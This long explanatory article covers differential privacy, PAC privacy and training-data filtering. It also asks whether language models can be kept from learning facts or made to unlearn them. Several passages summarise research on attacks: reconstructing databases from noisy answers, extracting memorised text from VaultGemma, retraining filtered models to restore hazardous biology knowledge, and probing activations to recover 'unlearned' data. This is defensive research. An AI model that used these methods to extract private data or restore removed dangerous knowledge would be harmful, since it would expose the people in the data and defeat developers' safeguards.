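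Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala showed in 2011 that related records cause a similar problem. Suppose an adversary knows that a contagious disease has infected either all ten members of Bob's family or none, and considers both equally likely. A hospital publishes a differentially private count of the infected members, with an epsilon of 0.5. The two possible counts differ by ten, so the likelihood ratio can be as high as e^5, or about 148. The adversary can become 99.3% sure that Bob is ill. If Bob's record were unrelated to the others, the limit would be 62%.

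Swanberg and colleagues conclude that independence between records is a fundamental requirement of differential privacy. Limits on how far a belief can move from where it started do need this assumption, but the guarantee of Kasiviswanathan and Smith does not. If the hospital had replaced Bob's record with "not infected", the count would have been 0 or 9, and the adversary could still have become 98.9% sure. Bob is right to feel exposed, but his own record adds less than half a percentage point, so withholding it would hardly have helped.

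### Too many accurate answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that answering too many questions about a database too accurately exposes its private data, even without related records or side information. Suppose a database holds a secret bit for each of 1,000 people. For any group of them, it returns the number whose bit is 1, with an error of at most 10. An adversary asks about every possible group, then searches for any list of 1,000 bits that fits all the answers to within 10.

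Some people may have a 1 on the adversary's list but a 0 in the database. The list's count for this group equals the size of the group, while the true count is 0. Both counts are within 10 of the database's answer, so the group has at most 20 members. The same argument shows that at most 20 people have a 0 on the list but a 1 in the database. The list is therefore wrong about at most 40 people, and right about at least 96% of the people in the database.

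No real adversary could ask about all 2^1000 groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that needs not many more random questions than there are people. It recovers almost the whole database if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 here. With randomised response, the estimated total for all 1,000 people would typically be off by about 27, so the noise is already roughly the size needed to prevent this attack.

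The composition rules show the same problem in advance. If a database answers 1,000 such questions with an average error of 10 each, every answer has an epsilon of 0.1. The total epsilon is 100 by simple addition, or about 27 by the better rule with a delta of one in a million, and both are too large for the guarantee to have any practical meaning.

### When the guarantee is only an average

Limiting the average leak instead of the worst one might require less noise, but it would not protect everyone. In a counterexample from Kasiviswanathan and Smith, a database holds a secret bit for each of a million people, and the name and bit of one person chosen at random are published. Each person has only a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, but someone is always exposed completely.

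Suppose a procedure picks one of a million people at random and publishes that person's name and bit. It isn't ε-differentially private for any finite ε, because the output "Bob, 1" has a probability of one in a million if Bob's bit is 1 and zero if it is 0, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Several average measures nevertheless make the procedure look extremely safe. Changing one person's bit affects the output only if the procedure chooses that person, so the total variation distance is one in a million. A test of Bob's bit with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a power of at most 5.0001%, below the 13.6% that differential privacy allows for an ε of 1. The output also holds at most a millionth of a bit of information about Bob on average. The procedure does satisfy approximate differential privacy with a delta of one in a million, which is why delta has to be much smaller than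 one divided by the number of people.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a definition that limits the mutual information between one record and the output, given all the other records, for every possible prior. The random-record procedure satisfies even this definition with a limit of a millionth of a bit, because the definition still averages over the outputs.

Privacy guarantees that average over people have another weakness. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, imagine publishing the average wealth of a hundred Amazon employees with COVID-19. A little noise would hide any typical employee. But if the average is over a billion dollars, readers will conclude that Jeff Bezos was among them. Unlike a statistician's wrong assumption about the data, a leak cannot be corrected later.

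### PAC privacy

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy is a recent attempt to make guarantees based on mutual information practical. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines it as a game in which an adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the random process that generated the data, tries to guess something about the data. The organisation that holds the data decides what counts as a successful guess, such as naming one record correctly. The procedure is private if no adversary can succeed more often than a specified rate.

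By the data-processing inequality, a limit on the mutual information between the data and the output also limits the adversary's success at any such task. To enforce this limit, the organisation can run the procedure on many data sets from the same random process, measure how much the outputs vary, and add noise to match. It does not need to analyse the procedure mathematically. If the output hardly depends on the data set, the organisation needs to add very little noise.

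Whether PAC privacy rules out the random-record procedure depends on which information it limits. One version, which Xiao and Devadas give for individuals, limits the information about a single record. Here that is a millionth of a bit, so the procedure passes. Another version limits the information about the whole data set. The published bit then counts in full, however many people there are. One bit can be enough to answer any yes/no question, so this version limits the adversary's success rate only to 100%, which is useless, and the organisation would have to add noise.

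Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) use the version for the whole data set in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*. They trained image classifiers on random selections from a pool of images, each with a 50% chance of being included, and let users see only noisy predictions. The system classified 87.79% of test images correctly. After a million queries, an adversary who knows the whole pool has at most a 51.08% chance of guessing correctly whether a given image was included. By comparison, the best result they cite for differentially private training from scratch on the same images is 72.32% with an epsilon of 1. With the same epsilon, differentially private fine-tuning of a model already trained on public images reaches 94.7%. Both methods protect a model that anyone can then download and query without limit.

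Zhu and colleagues equate their 51.08% success rate with an epsilon of 0.04, but this conversion only compares average success rates. By the same conversion, the random-record procedure would have an epsilon of 0.000002. They limit the information leaked over a million queries to about 0.0003 bits. That limit alone would permit a procedure that reveals one person's bit about once in 3,000 runs and publishes nothing otherwise, although their own system adds bell-curve noise and doesn't behave this way.

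Defenders of PAC privacy accept that differential privacy gives the stronger guarantee, but they argue that it is often impractical. In *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization*, Xiao and Devadas (2025) point out that differential privacy requires knowing how much a single record could ever change the output, which is generally infeasible to calculate for complicated programs. Developers then have to use loose limits and add far more noise than they need. PAC privacy works for any program that developers can run many times. It assumes that the data are random, but the organisation can make this true itself by using a random selection of its records. An adversary who knows less than PAC privacy's definition assumes can only do worse.

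The organisation can also choose a stricter definition of success. If the records are long numbers instead of bits, and naming any one of them counts as a success, an adversary who sees the output of the random-record procedure succeeds every time, so the procedure would fail PAC privacy. But the organisation has to think of the right definition, whereas differential privacy rules out the procedure without one.

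Side information is harder to deal with. Steinke and Ullman stress that assumptions in a definition of privacy are assumptions about the adversary, and that they can fail even if the data really are as random as assumed. For example, an employer that knows only that two of its employees have expensive medical conditions can't tell which two. If it finds out that the number was one before Bob joined, it knows that he is the second. Zhu and colleagues assume that the adversary learns which records the system used only through the system's answers. If some of this information leaks elsewhere, one has to recalculate the limit with the adversary's new knowledge, as Xiao and Devadas note, whereas a differentially private procedure needs no recalculation.

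Critics also object that such definitions don't work for repeated releases. Ted explains in *Why not differential privacy?* that two outputs may each be safe against an adversary with limited knowledge but unsafe together. Zhu and colleagues solve this for their own system. After each answer, it calculates what an ideal adversary would now believe and adjusts the noise for the next answer. The total leak is then the sum of the leaks from each answer, even if the adversary chooses its questions to learn as much as possible. This doesn't cover releases by other organisations, which the system has no information about.

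### Guarantees that depend on computing power

All the definitions so far allow the adversary unlimited computing power. Computational differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov and colleagues introduced in 2009, requires the inequality to hold, up to a negligible error, only for tests that an adversary could carry out in a reasonable time.

Suppose an organisation publishes a differentially private count and an encrypted copy of the whole database, but keeps the key secret. The key is far shorter than the database. An adversary with unlimited time could try every key and read the records, so the release as a whole is not differentially private. It is still computationally differentially private if no feasible method can break the encryption. In the terms used for ciphers, this is a computational barrier, not an information barrier. If a more capable AI system found a fast way to break the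 encryption, the guarantee would fail, even for copies the adversary saved years earlier.

Organisations accept this risk because a guarantee that holds only against feasible attacks can allow much more accurate results. Suppose two hospitals each hold a list with one bit per patient and want to know in how many places their lists differ, without trusting each other or anyone else. McGregor and colleagues proved in 2010 that protection against adversaries with unlimited computing power requires an error that grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, which is on the order of a thousand for a million patients. With encryption that only has to withstand feasible attacks, the hospitals can compute the answer jointly and add noise of a few units.

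In practice, even ordinary differential privacy usually protects only against adversaries with limited computing power. The proofs assume truly random noise, but most software generates its noise from a short random seed by a fixed rule. An adversary with unlimited time could try every seed, subtract the noise it would have produced, and see which results make sense. If the software has published enough numbers, only the right seed will fit. The same gap between theory and practice exposed the Soviet one-time pads, and closing it requires fresh physical randomness for every release.

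## Can a language model be trained so that it never learns a given fact?

A developer who wants to keep a fact out of a language model has two main options. The first is to train with differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that no single piece of text has much influence on the finished model. The guarantee applies to pieces of text rather than facts, so the model may still learn a fact that appears in many of them. The second is data filtering, which targets the fact directly by removing text about it before training, but nobody has proved how much a model can still infer from the remaining text.

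### Clipping and noise

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. For each passage, the training software computes a gradient, a list of the small changes to the parameters that would most improve the prediction. Ordinary training averages the gradients for each batch of passages and uses the average to change the parameters. It doesn't limit the size of one passage's gradient, so an unusual passage can have a large effect.

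In 2016 Abadi and colleagues introduced a private version with four steps:

1. Choose the batch at random, giving every passage the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate each passage's gradient separately, and if it is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit (clipping).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add bell-curve noise to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and change the parameters.

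After clipping, one passage can change the total by at most the limit. The noise helps hide changes of that size, as it does in a published count of patients. As with any differentially private output, the guarantee holds whatever people later do with the finished model, even if they have all its parameters.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or a page or two of text, as one record. Training took 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences each. For any one sequence, epsilon is at most 2 and delta is at most 1.1 × 10^-10.

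In any one direction, the noise is typically about 0.6 times the clipping limit, so it doesn't fully hide a sequence. Suppose an adversary sees one noisy total, knows everything else about the batch, and thinks a particular sequence is equally likely to have been in the batch or not. The adversary can then guess correctly whether it was there up to 79% of the time. Most of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence is in about four of the 100,000 batches on average, and the adversary doesn't know which four.

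The noise still makes learning harder, because the software adds it in a billion directions at once. The combined noise vector is about 19,000 times as long as the largest gradient that one sequence can contribute, so a pattern needs support from many sequences to stand out. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, therefore advise using a much smaller model and much larger batches than in ordinary training. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Google model of the same size and 6.0 for a version of the 2019 model GPT-2.

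To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of the training text, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even allowing for a 10% difference, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some of their training text.

Delta is less reassuring because it is roughly one divided by the number of sequences, which is too large to rule out publishing a random sequence in full. Bell-curve noise doesn't fail this way, but you can't tell that from the two published numbers.

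### Protection for records, not facts

Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. The protection for a single sequence is weaker when the fact is easier to guess. With an epsilon of 2, training on the sequence can make any answer at most 7.4 times as likely. If a model trained without the sequence would state a secret code one time in a million, VaultGemma's chance of stating it is at most about 7 in a million. If that other model would correctly name a person's home town 10% of the time, VaultGemma's chance could be as high as 74%.

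For several sequences, the group rule multiplies epsilon by their number:

| Sequences with the code | Epsilon | Largest change in probability | Highest chance of stating a one-in-a-million code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 times | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | no useful limit |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | no useful limit |

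According to the technical report, the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and the formal guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. The guarantee may therefore give no useful protection to a person whose details are in just one document.

The group rule gives a worst case and doesn't show that the model reveals anything. A calculation for this training method might give a stricter limit. But there is evidence that VaultGemma reproduces repeated text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, point out that Google's random samples consist mostly of passages that occur once, which ordinary models rarely memorise either. They instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6%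 of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma2-2B, an ordinary model trained similarly but twice the size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

VaultGemma's training data aren't public, so nobody outside Google can count how often these passages appear in them. Some passages may be predictable. But in one case, Diwan and colleagues gave the model the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, and it produced the second half exactly. A random guess would succeed about once in 10^24 attempts. By the group rule, under which delta also grows, the code would have to be in at least 13 sequences for training to give this result a better than even chance.

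### Wrong answers instead of no answer

A model that hasn't learned a fact may still answer questions about it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles on given topics and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of claims were correct for VaultGemma, a differentially private model, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary model of the same size. VaultGemma had probably seen the real articles in training, but a version of GPT-2 released before they existed reached 39.1%.

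Ramesh and colleagues also trained an older model further on new articles, including some about AI products that didn't exist when it was first trained. Ordinary training raised the share of correct claims about AI from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private training with an epsilon of 8 lowered it slightly, to 31.6%, so the model seems to have learned none of the new facts. One likely reason for the false claims is that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

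To find out how often a fact must recur, they invented facts about fictional places and repeated each one up to 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned nothing even at 60 repetitions, although the group rule gives no useful protection to a fact repeated that often. Private training can therefore block a fact that its guarantee doesn't cover, but VaultGemma's completions show that it doesn't always do so, and testing the model is the only way to find out.

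Private training also treats a rare fact that should stay secret the same as a rare fact that everyone would like the model to learn. Using it to keep a model from learning about one dangerous subject weakens the model on every subject, and it protects least when the dangerous subject is widely discussed.

### Removing a subject from the data

Filtering avoids the general loss of knowledge but requires someone to decide what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their test questions covered harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective version ran those documents through a small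 classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, but the options in a multiple-choice question can give away part of the answer. On the original test, someone who always picked the longest of the four options would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

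O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards, added after training, could withstand. The new text contains the missing facts, so this resistance can't be an information barrier. It is a measure of how much effort an attacker needs. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and expect that getting good text would be the harder part for an attacker. The benign data sets and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

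Supplying the knowledge in the prompt takes far less effort. When a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. No method of choosing training data can prevent this, because the prompt is additional data. A model with a search tool can find such an abstract by itself.

To try to improve on filtering, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite an existing collection of biology papers so that the biology was false, then added the rewritten papers to the training text. Surprisingly, this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well on the test.

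Other attempts have had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss model and for some narrow scientific topics. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exact knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts and can arise from almost any text.

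### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents from the training data deletes much harmless text and still misses fragments scattered through other documents. The developers of GPT-2 removed documents in French, yet the model learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep a model from learning medicine, a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, while still letting it learn biology.

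Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark medical tokens in the training data, then filtered them in two ways. In one, the model could read the tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. With placeholders, the largest model did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. On two medical exams, models trained on filtered data scored around chance.

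Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the trend covers only small models. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse if much more capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they added a few more errors at random.

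They also point out that the classifier looks for text *about* medicine, whereas the aim is to remove text that *helps* a model with medicine. A passage about something else may also help, and such a filter will keep it.

### Working out what is missing

In 2024, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model can infer a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distances and directions between known cities and five cities identified only by code names, such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city it was paired with. When they later asked which city a code name stood for, without showing the model the statements again, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also often picked out a typical food of the coded city's country.

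The statements together determined the city, though none of them named it. One distance places the city on a circle around a known city. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which of the two is right. The reasoner also needs the locations of the known cities, which GPT-3.5 had learned in its earlier training. Removing the city's name from every document therefore left the city identifiable, in the sense used for Koopmans's market.

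In another experiment, the models combined evidence from many documents. Each training document held the result of one coin toss, and the models had to tell whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Even an ideal reasoner needs about 122 tosses to be right 90% of the time. For 22 of 24 trained versions of GPT-3.5, the probabilities the model gave for the two biases were enough to identify the right coin.

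Treutlein and colleagues made the task easier than it would be in practice. Their training text was almost entirely relevant clues, and code names linked them. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct anything dangerous. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now far behind the best models.

Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training documents to explain examples they meet later in training. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models trained on text with certain passages removed could still complete some of those passages word for word. One was a numbered list of US presidents with their years in office. Deleting one version of such a list removes hardly any information, because the same names and dates are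 in many other documents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat this test, in which many of the memorised passages found were software licences and other standard wording, which also exist in many slightly different copies.

A test from November 2026 comes closer to what a developer would do. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that each link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then trained a second model without the sentences that mention both names of a fact the first model had learned. If one of the names was fairly rare, they removed every sentence that mentions it. The first model got 20.5% of the facts right, or about 660. The second model's score was only 3.2 percentage points lower. It still got about 400 of those 660 right, along with some that the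 first model had got wrong.

The second model may not have inferred the missing facts from clues. The filter may have missed some mentions, since a text can refer to a place in many ways or spread a fact over two sentences. The model could also have guessed some answers, because one that always gives London as a birthplace will sometimes be right, however the question is phrased. Either way, a developer who deleted the obvious sentences and assumed the facts were gone would have been mostly wrong.

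The gains have a different explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing the sentences about Warsaw made it a less likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals, so the second model could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

### What a proof about filtering would require

Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text that a filter has approved. No theory predicts a model's abilities from the contents of its training data. But a proof about filtering would not have to predict what any particular model learns. By the data-processing inequality, a trained model can't hold more information about the missing fact than the remaining text does, provided nothing else in the training depends on that fact. A limit on the information in that text would therefore apply to every training method and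 model size, including future ones. This limit is hard to calculate because it requires knowing how probable the remaining text would have been if the fact had been different, which means knowing what people would have written in that case.

A language model can be kept from learning an arbitrary secret. Suppose a bank's computer picks a four-digit PIN at random, and only one email in the training data contains it. If the developer deletes that email, and nobody wrote or did anything else because of the PIN, the remaining text would have been the same whatever the PIN was. The mutual information between the PIN and the remaining text is then zero, and no model trained on that text can have a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN. Deletion gives stronger protection than private training, but the developer has to find the email, whereas private training protects every sequence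 without anyone having to identify the secret.

A filter can reveal the PIN even if it removes every copy. Suppose the developer deletes every document that contains the PIN's four digits in a row. A large collection of text normally contains all 10,000 four-digit numbers, so afterwards the PIN is the only one missing. The remaining text still holds all 13.3 bits of information about it. To avoid this, the developer has to choose what to delete in a way that doesn't depend on the PIN's value, for example by deleting all emails from the bank.

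Laws of nature are among the hardest facts to keep from a language model. Suppose a developer removes every statement that water expands when it freezes from the training data. The remaining text still mentions floating ice, burst pipes and bottles that crack in the freezer. If water shrank when it froze, people would have written different things about all of these, so the likelihood ratio between expansion and shrinkage is enormous. Unless the filter also removes all these traces, the text still contains enough information to infer the fact. At most, the inference is computationally difficult, and a more capable model might manage it.

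A model's failure to draw such an inference is therefore weak evidence that a better one would fail too. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed all examples of certain grammatical patterns. Their models might have been able to infer the rules from related sentences, but the larger models fell to around chance or below on three of the four patterns. In earlier experiments they cite, models did learn a rare construction ("a beautiful five days") from related ones after researchers removed all examples of it.

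Many facts lie between these extremes. A person's birthplace, for example, is related to their name, their language and where they went to school. One could estimate how many bits these clues provide by testing how well they predict other people's birthplaces. Such an estimate can show that a filter has failed, but not that it has succeeded, because the remaining text may contain clues that no one thought to test.

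Private training has the same weakness. The group for a given fact consists of every sequence that would have been different if the fact had been different, whether or not it states the fact. That group is one sequence for the PIN but may be millions for freezing water, in which case the group rule guarantees nothing.

Filtering and private training can support each other when the fact is an arbitrary secret. Suppose a filter misses two sequences containing a random code that a model would guess one time in a million without having seen it. Filtering alone gives no guarantee, but private training with an epsilon of 2 per sequence keeps the chance of revealing the code below about 55 in a million. The developer still has to be confident that the filter missed no more than two sequences, and nobody has a way to establish that for a subject that people discuss in thousands of documents.

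## Can information be removed from a model after training?

A filter has to find unwanted text before training starts, but often the reason to remove something comes up only later, when a person asks a company to delete their data, as European law allows, or developers discover that a model has learned something dangerous. Deleting the text from the company's records doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it no longer reflects the data being removed.

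The strictest form of removal is exact unlearning. Under the usual standard, given in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025), the unlearned model must have the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. The standard compares distributions because training involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so training twice on the same data gives two different models.

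### What retraining guarantees

Suppose a company deletes Bob's record and trains a new model from scratch on everyone else's. Let *B* be Bob's record, *R* the remaining records and *M* the new model. The training software computes *M* from *R* and fresh random numbers, so *M* tells someone who already knows *R* nothing about *B*:

I(*B*; *M* | *R*) = 0

If a model is retrained from scratch on only the retained data *R*, even an adversary who has every parameter can't learn anything from the model about the removed data beyond what *R* already reveals. A procedure that needs less computation has the same guarantee if its output always has the same distribution as the retrained models, because that distribution depends only on *R*.

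As with differential privacy, the guarantee doesn't cover what the remaining records reveal about Bob. The company also has to keep Bob's record from influencing the model in other ways. If training starts from the old parameters instead of random ones, or reuses a setting that engineers chose because it suited the old data, the new model may still depend on *B*.

### Cheaper ways to forget a record

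In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded retraining, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The company divides its records into, say, 20 groups called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Bob's record influenced only one model, so the company has to retrain only that one. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle from borrowed bricks and using each friend's bricks in a single wall. The method saves less computation when deletion requests arrive together, since 20 requests from random people affect about 13 of the 20 shards. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make the combined answers less accurate.

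Certified removal, which Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows a small difference from retraining and measures it with the epsilon of differential privacy. For any set *S* of possible models:

Pr[model after removal is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *S*]

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Certified removal limits how much of a record's influence remains after deletion. Differential privacy limits that influence from the start, so a model trained with it meets the definition (apart from any delta) even if the company does nothing. VaultGemma, for example, in effect already meets it for any single training sequence, with an epsilon of 2.

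The simplest case is a model that consists only of an average. If 100 salaries average $50,000 and Bob's is $99,500, a company can remove his by subtracting it from the total and dividing by 99, which gives exactly $49,500. Guo and colleagues do something similar for logistic regression and other linear models whose training loss has a single minimum. They use the slope and curvature of the loss at the old minimum to estimate the new one without the deleted record, and move the parameters there in one step. The estimate is slightly off, and the error could reveal something about the deleted record, so they add enough noise during training to hide it.

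Training a neural network has no single best solution, and no useful limit is known for the error of a step that removes a record. Guo and colleagues therefore cover neural networks only when the record is removed from the last layer and the earlier layers were trained either without it or with differential privacy.

### Forgetting without the remaining data

Sharded retraining and certified removal both use the remaining data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that, for some ways of training, no procedure can remove the information in deleted records from a model using only the trained model and those records.

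Suppose a model stores only the lowest dose of a drug that has caused a reaction. In one data set, patients reacted to 20, 30 and 90 milligrams, and in another to 20, 80 and 90. The model stores 20 in both cases. If the patient who took 20 milligrams asks for their record to be deleted, retraining would give 30 with the first data set and 80 with the second. A deletion procedure that receives only the model and that record has the same input in both cases, so it cannot determine which result is right. The retrained model is underdetermined, in the same sense as Koopmans's demand curve.

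Accepting an approximate result doesn't help much. Suppose the procedure may add noise, but must leave a model unchanged at least 99% of the time when there is nothing to delete. Its output is compared with a retrained model that has the same noise. With the first data set, the retrained model differs from 30 at most 1% of the time, so the probability that the procedure's output differs from 30 is at most e^ε × 1%. With the second data set, the same limit applies to outputs that differ from 80. Every output differs from 30, from 80 or from both, so the two limits must add up to at least 100%. This requires ε to be at least 3.9, which is a weak guarantee.

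Radić and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, using a related measure of how close two distributions are. They show that for the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, no fixed epsilon is large enough to keep the output useful on every data set.

A model can avoid the problem by storing more information about its training data. For a model like the one above, trained on 100 records from a range of 102,400 possible values, Radić and colleagues' formulas give a case where ordinary training keeps 10 bits of information about the data, but accurate deletion of up to 50 records would require about 500 bits. A model built to forget on request may therefore have to memorise more personal data. Large neural networks already memorise a great deal, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a deletion procedure could use that memorised information.

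### Removing a record or removing a fact

These definitions all concern the influence of particular records. If a thousand documents state that Mount Fuji is a volcano, exact unlearning of one of them should leave the model's knowledge of the fact intact. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge instead wants the model to lack the fact, no matter which documents taught it. Even then, as with filtering, it may be possible to infer the fact from others.

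Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that a model may stop calling Mount Fuji a volcano but still retain the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They used five unlearning methods to try to remove 200 facts from each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They asked the models about related facts and had another AI system judge how strongly those answers alone implied the deleted fact. In most settings, the methods were at least 20% less effective by this measure than when the models were tested only on the deleted fact. In more than half, the drop was over 30%.

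One model, for instance, could no longer reliably tell whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still stored the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These facts make the deleted one more likely but don't prove it, since the owner could have bought a building that someone else designed.

Methods that removed facts more thoroughly often did more damage. One method made the deleted facts 90% less inferable, but the model then gave its original answer to only 17.5% of questions about unrelated facts concerning the same people and places. Better methods could avoid much of this damage, but some loss is unavoidable when other facts imply the deleted one, because the developer has to remove some of them too.

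### Hiding an answer or erasing it

Retraining a large language model for every removal request would be too expensive, so developers usually train the finished model briefly on top of its original training. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. Other methods train the model to prefer different answers, or scramble its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) when the unwanted subject comes up. None of these methods offers the guarantee that retraining does.

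Sun, Manakul and colleagues argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) that many unlearning methods add false information without removing the true information. A model trained with one of these methods said that the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born in New York. It also placed the German village of Rantzau, the birthplace of another person it was supposed to forget, in New York State. A model that has only learned a wrong answer may still pick the right one in a yes/no or multiple-choice question. Sun and colleagues instead trained models to assign equal probability to all the choices, and one of them then declined to answer 92.7% of open questions about the forgotten people. But this is also a change in behaviour, and the model may still store the answers it declines to give.

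Goel and colleagues therefore looked inside the models. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recognise texts from the set that the model was supposed to forget. The probes could still do so after every major method they tested. To measure what had survived, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model, and estimated how much information about membership in that set the two models share. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a set of invented author biographies:

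| Method | Standard forgetting score | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent, plus ordinary training on other data | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Preference for other answers (NPO) | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Simplified version of NPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Scrambled activations (RMU) | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.00 | 0.002 |

If half of the texts belong to the forgotten set, 0.41 bits are enough for an ideal reasoner to classify at least 70% of them correctly. The standard score, which compares a model's outputs with those of a retrained model, doesn't capture all of the remaining information. It is almost the same for the last two unlearning methods, although one leaves nearly twice as much information as the other. The amount left also predicted how easily further training could restore the forgotten material, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71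 across three model families.

A probe finds only the information it can read, so its result is a lower limit on how much remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) used stronger probes that generate whole answers from a single layer's activations. Scrambling the activations had looked effective on questions about hazardous biology in earlier tests with linear probes, but the stronger probes recovered a substantial amount of the information.

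Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain why a model's output may not reveal a secret that its activations still contain. A language model's last layer turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a part of the activations that affects all scores equally can contain a secret without influencing the output. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how much the output reveals about the secret, which falls to zero as the last layer becomes insensitive to the secret. It also gives a lower limit on how much information about the secret the activations contain, and this limit doesn't depend on the last layer.

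The theorem as printed assumes that the activations vary at random even when the preceding text is fixed. In an ordinary language model, the preceding text determines the activations, so the formulas don't strictly apply. The main conclusion doesn't need the assumption, because a last layer whose output doesn't depend on one of its inputs doesn't restrict what that input contains.

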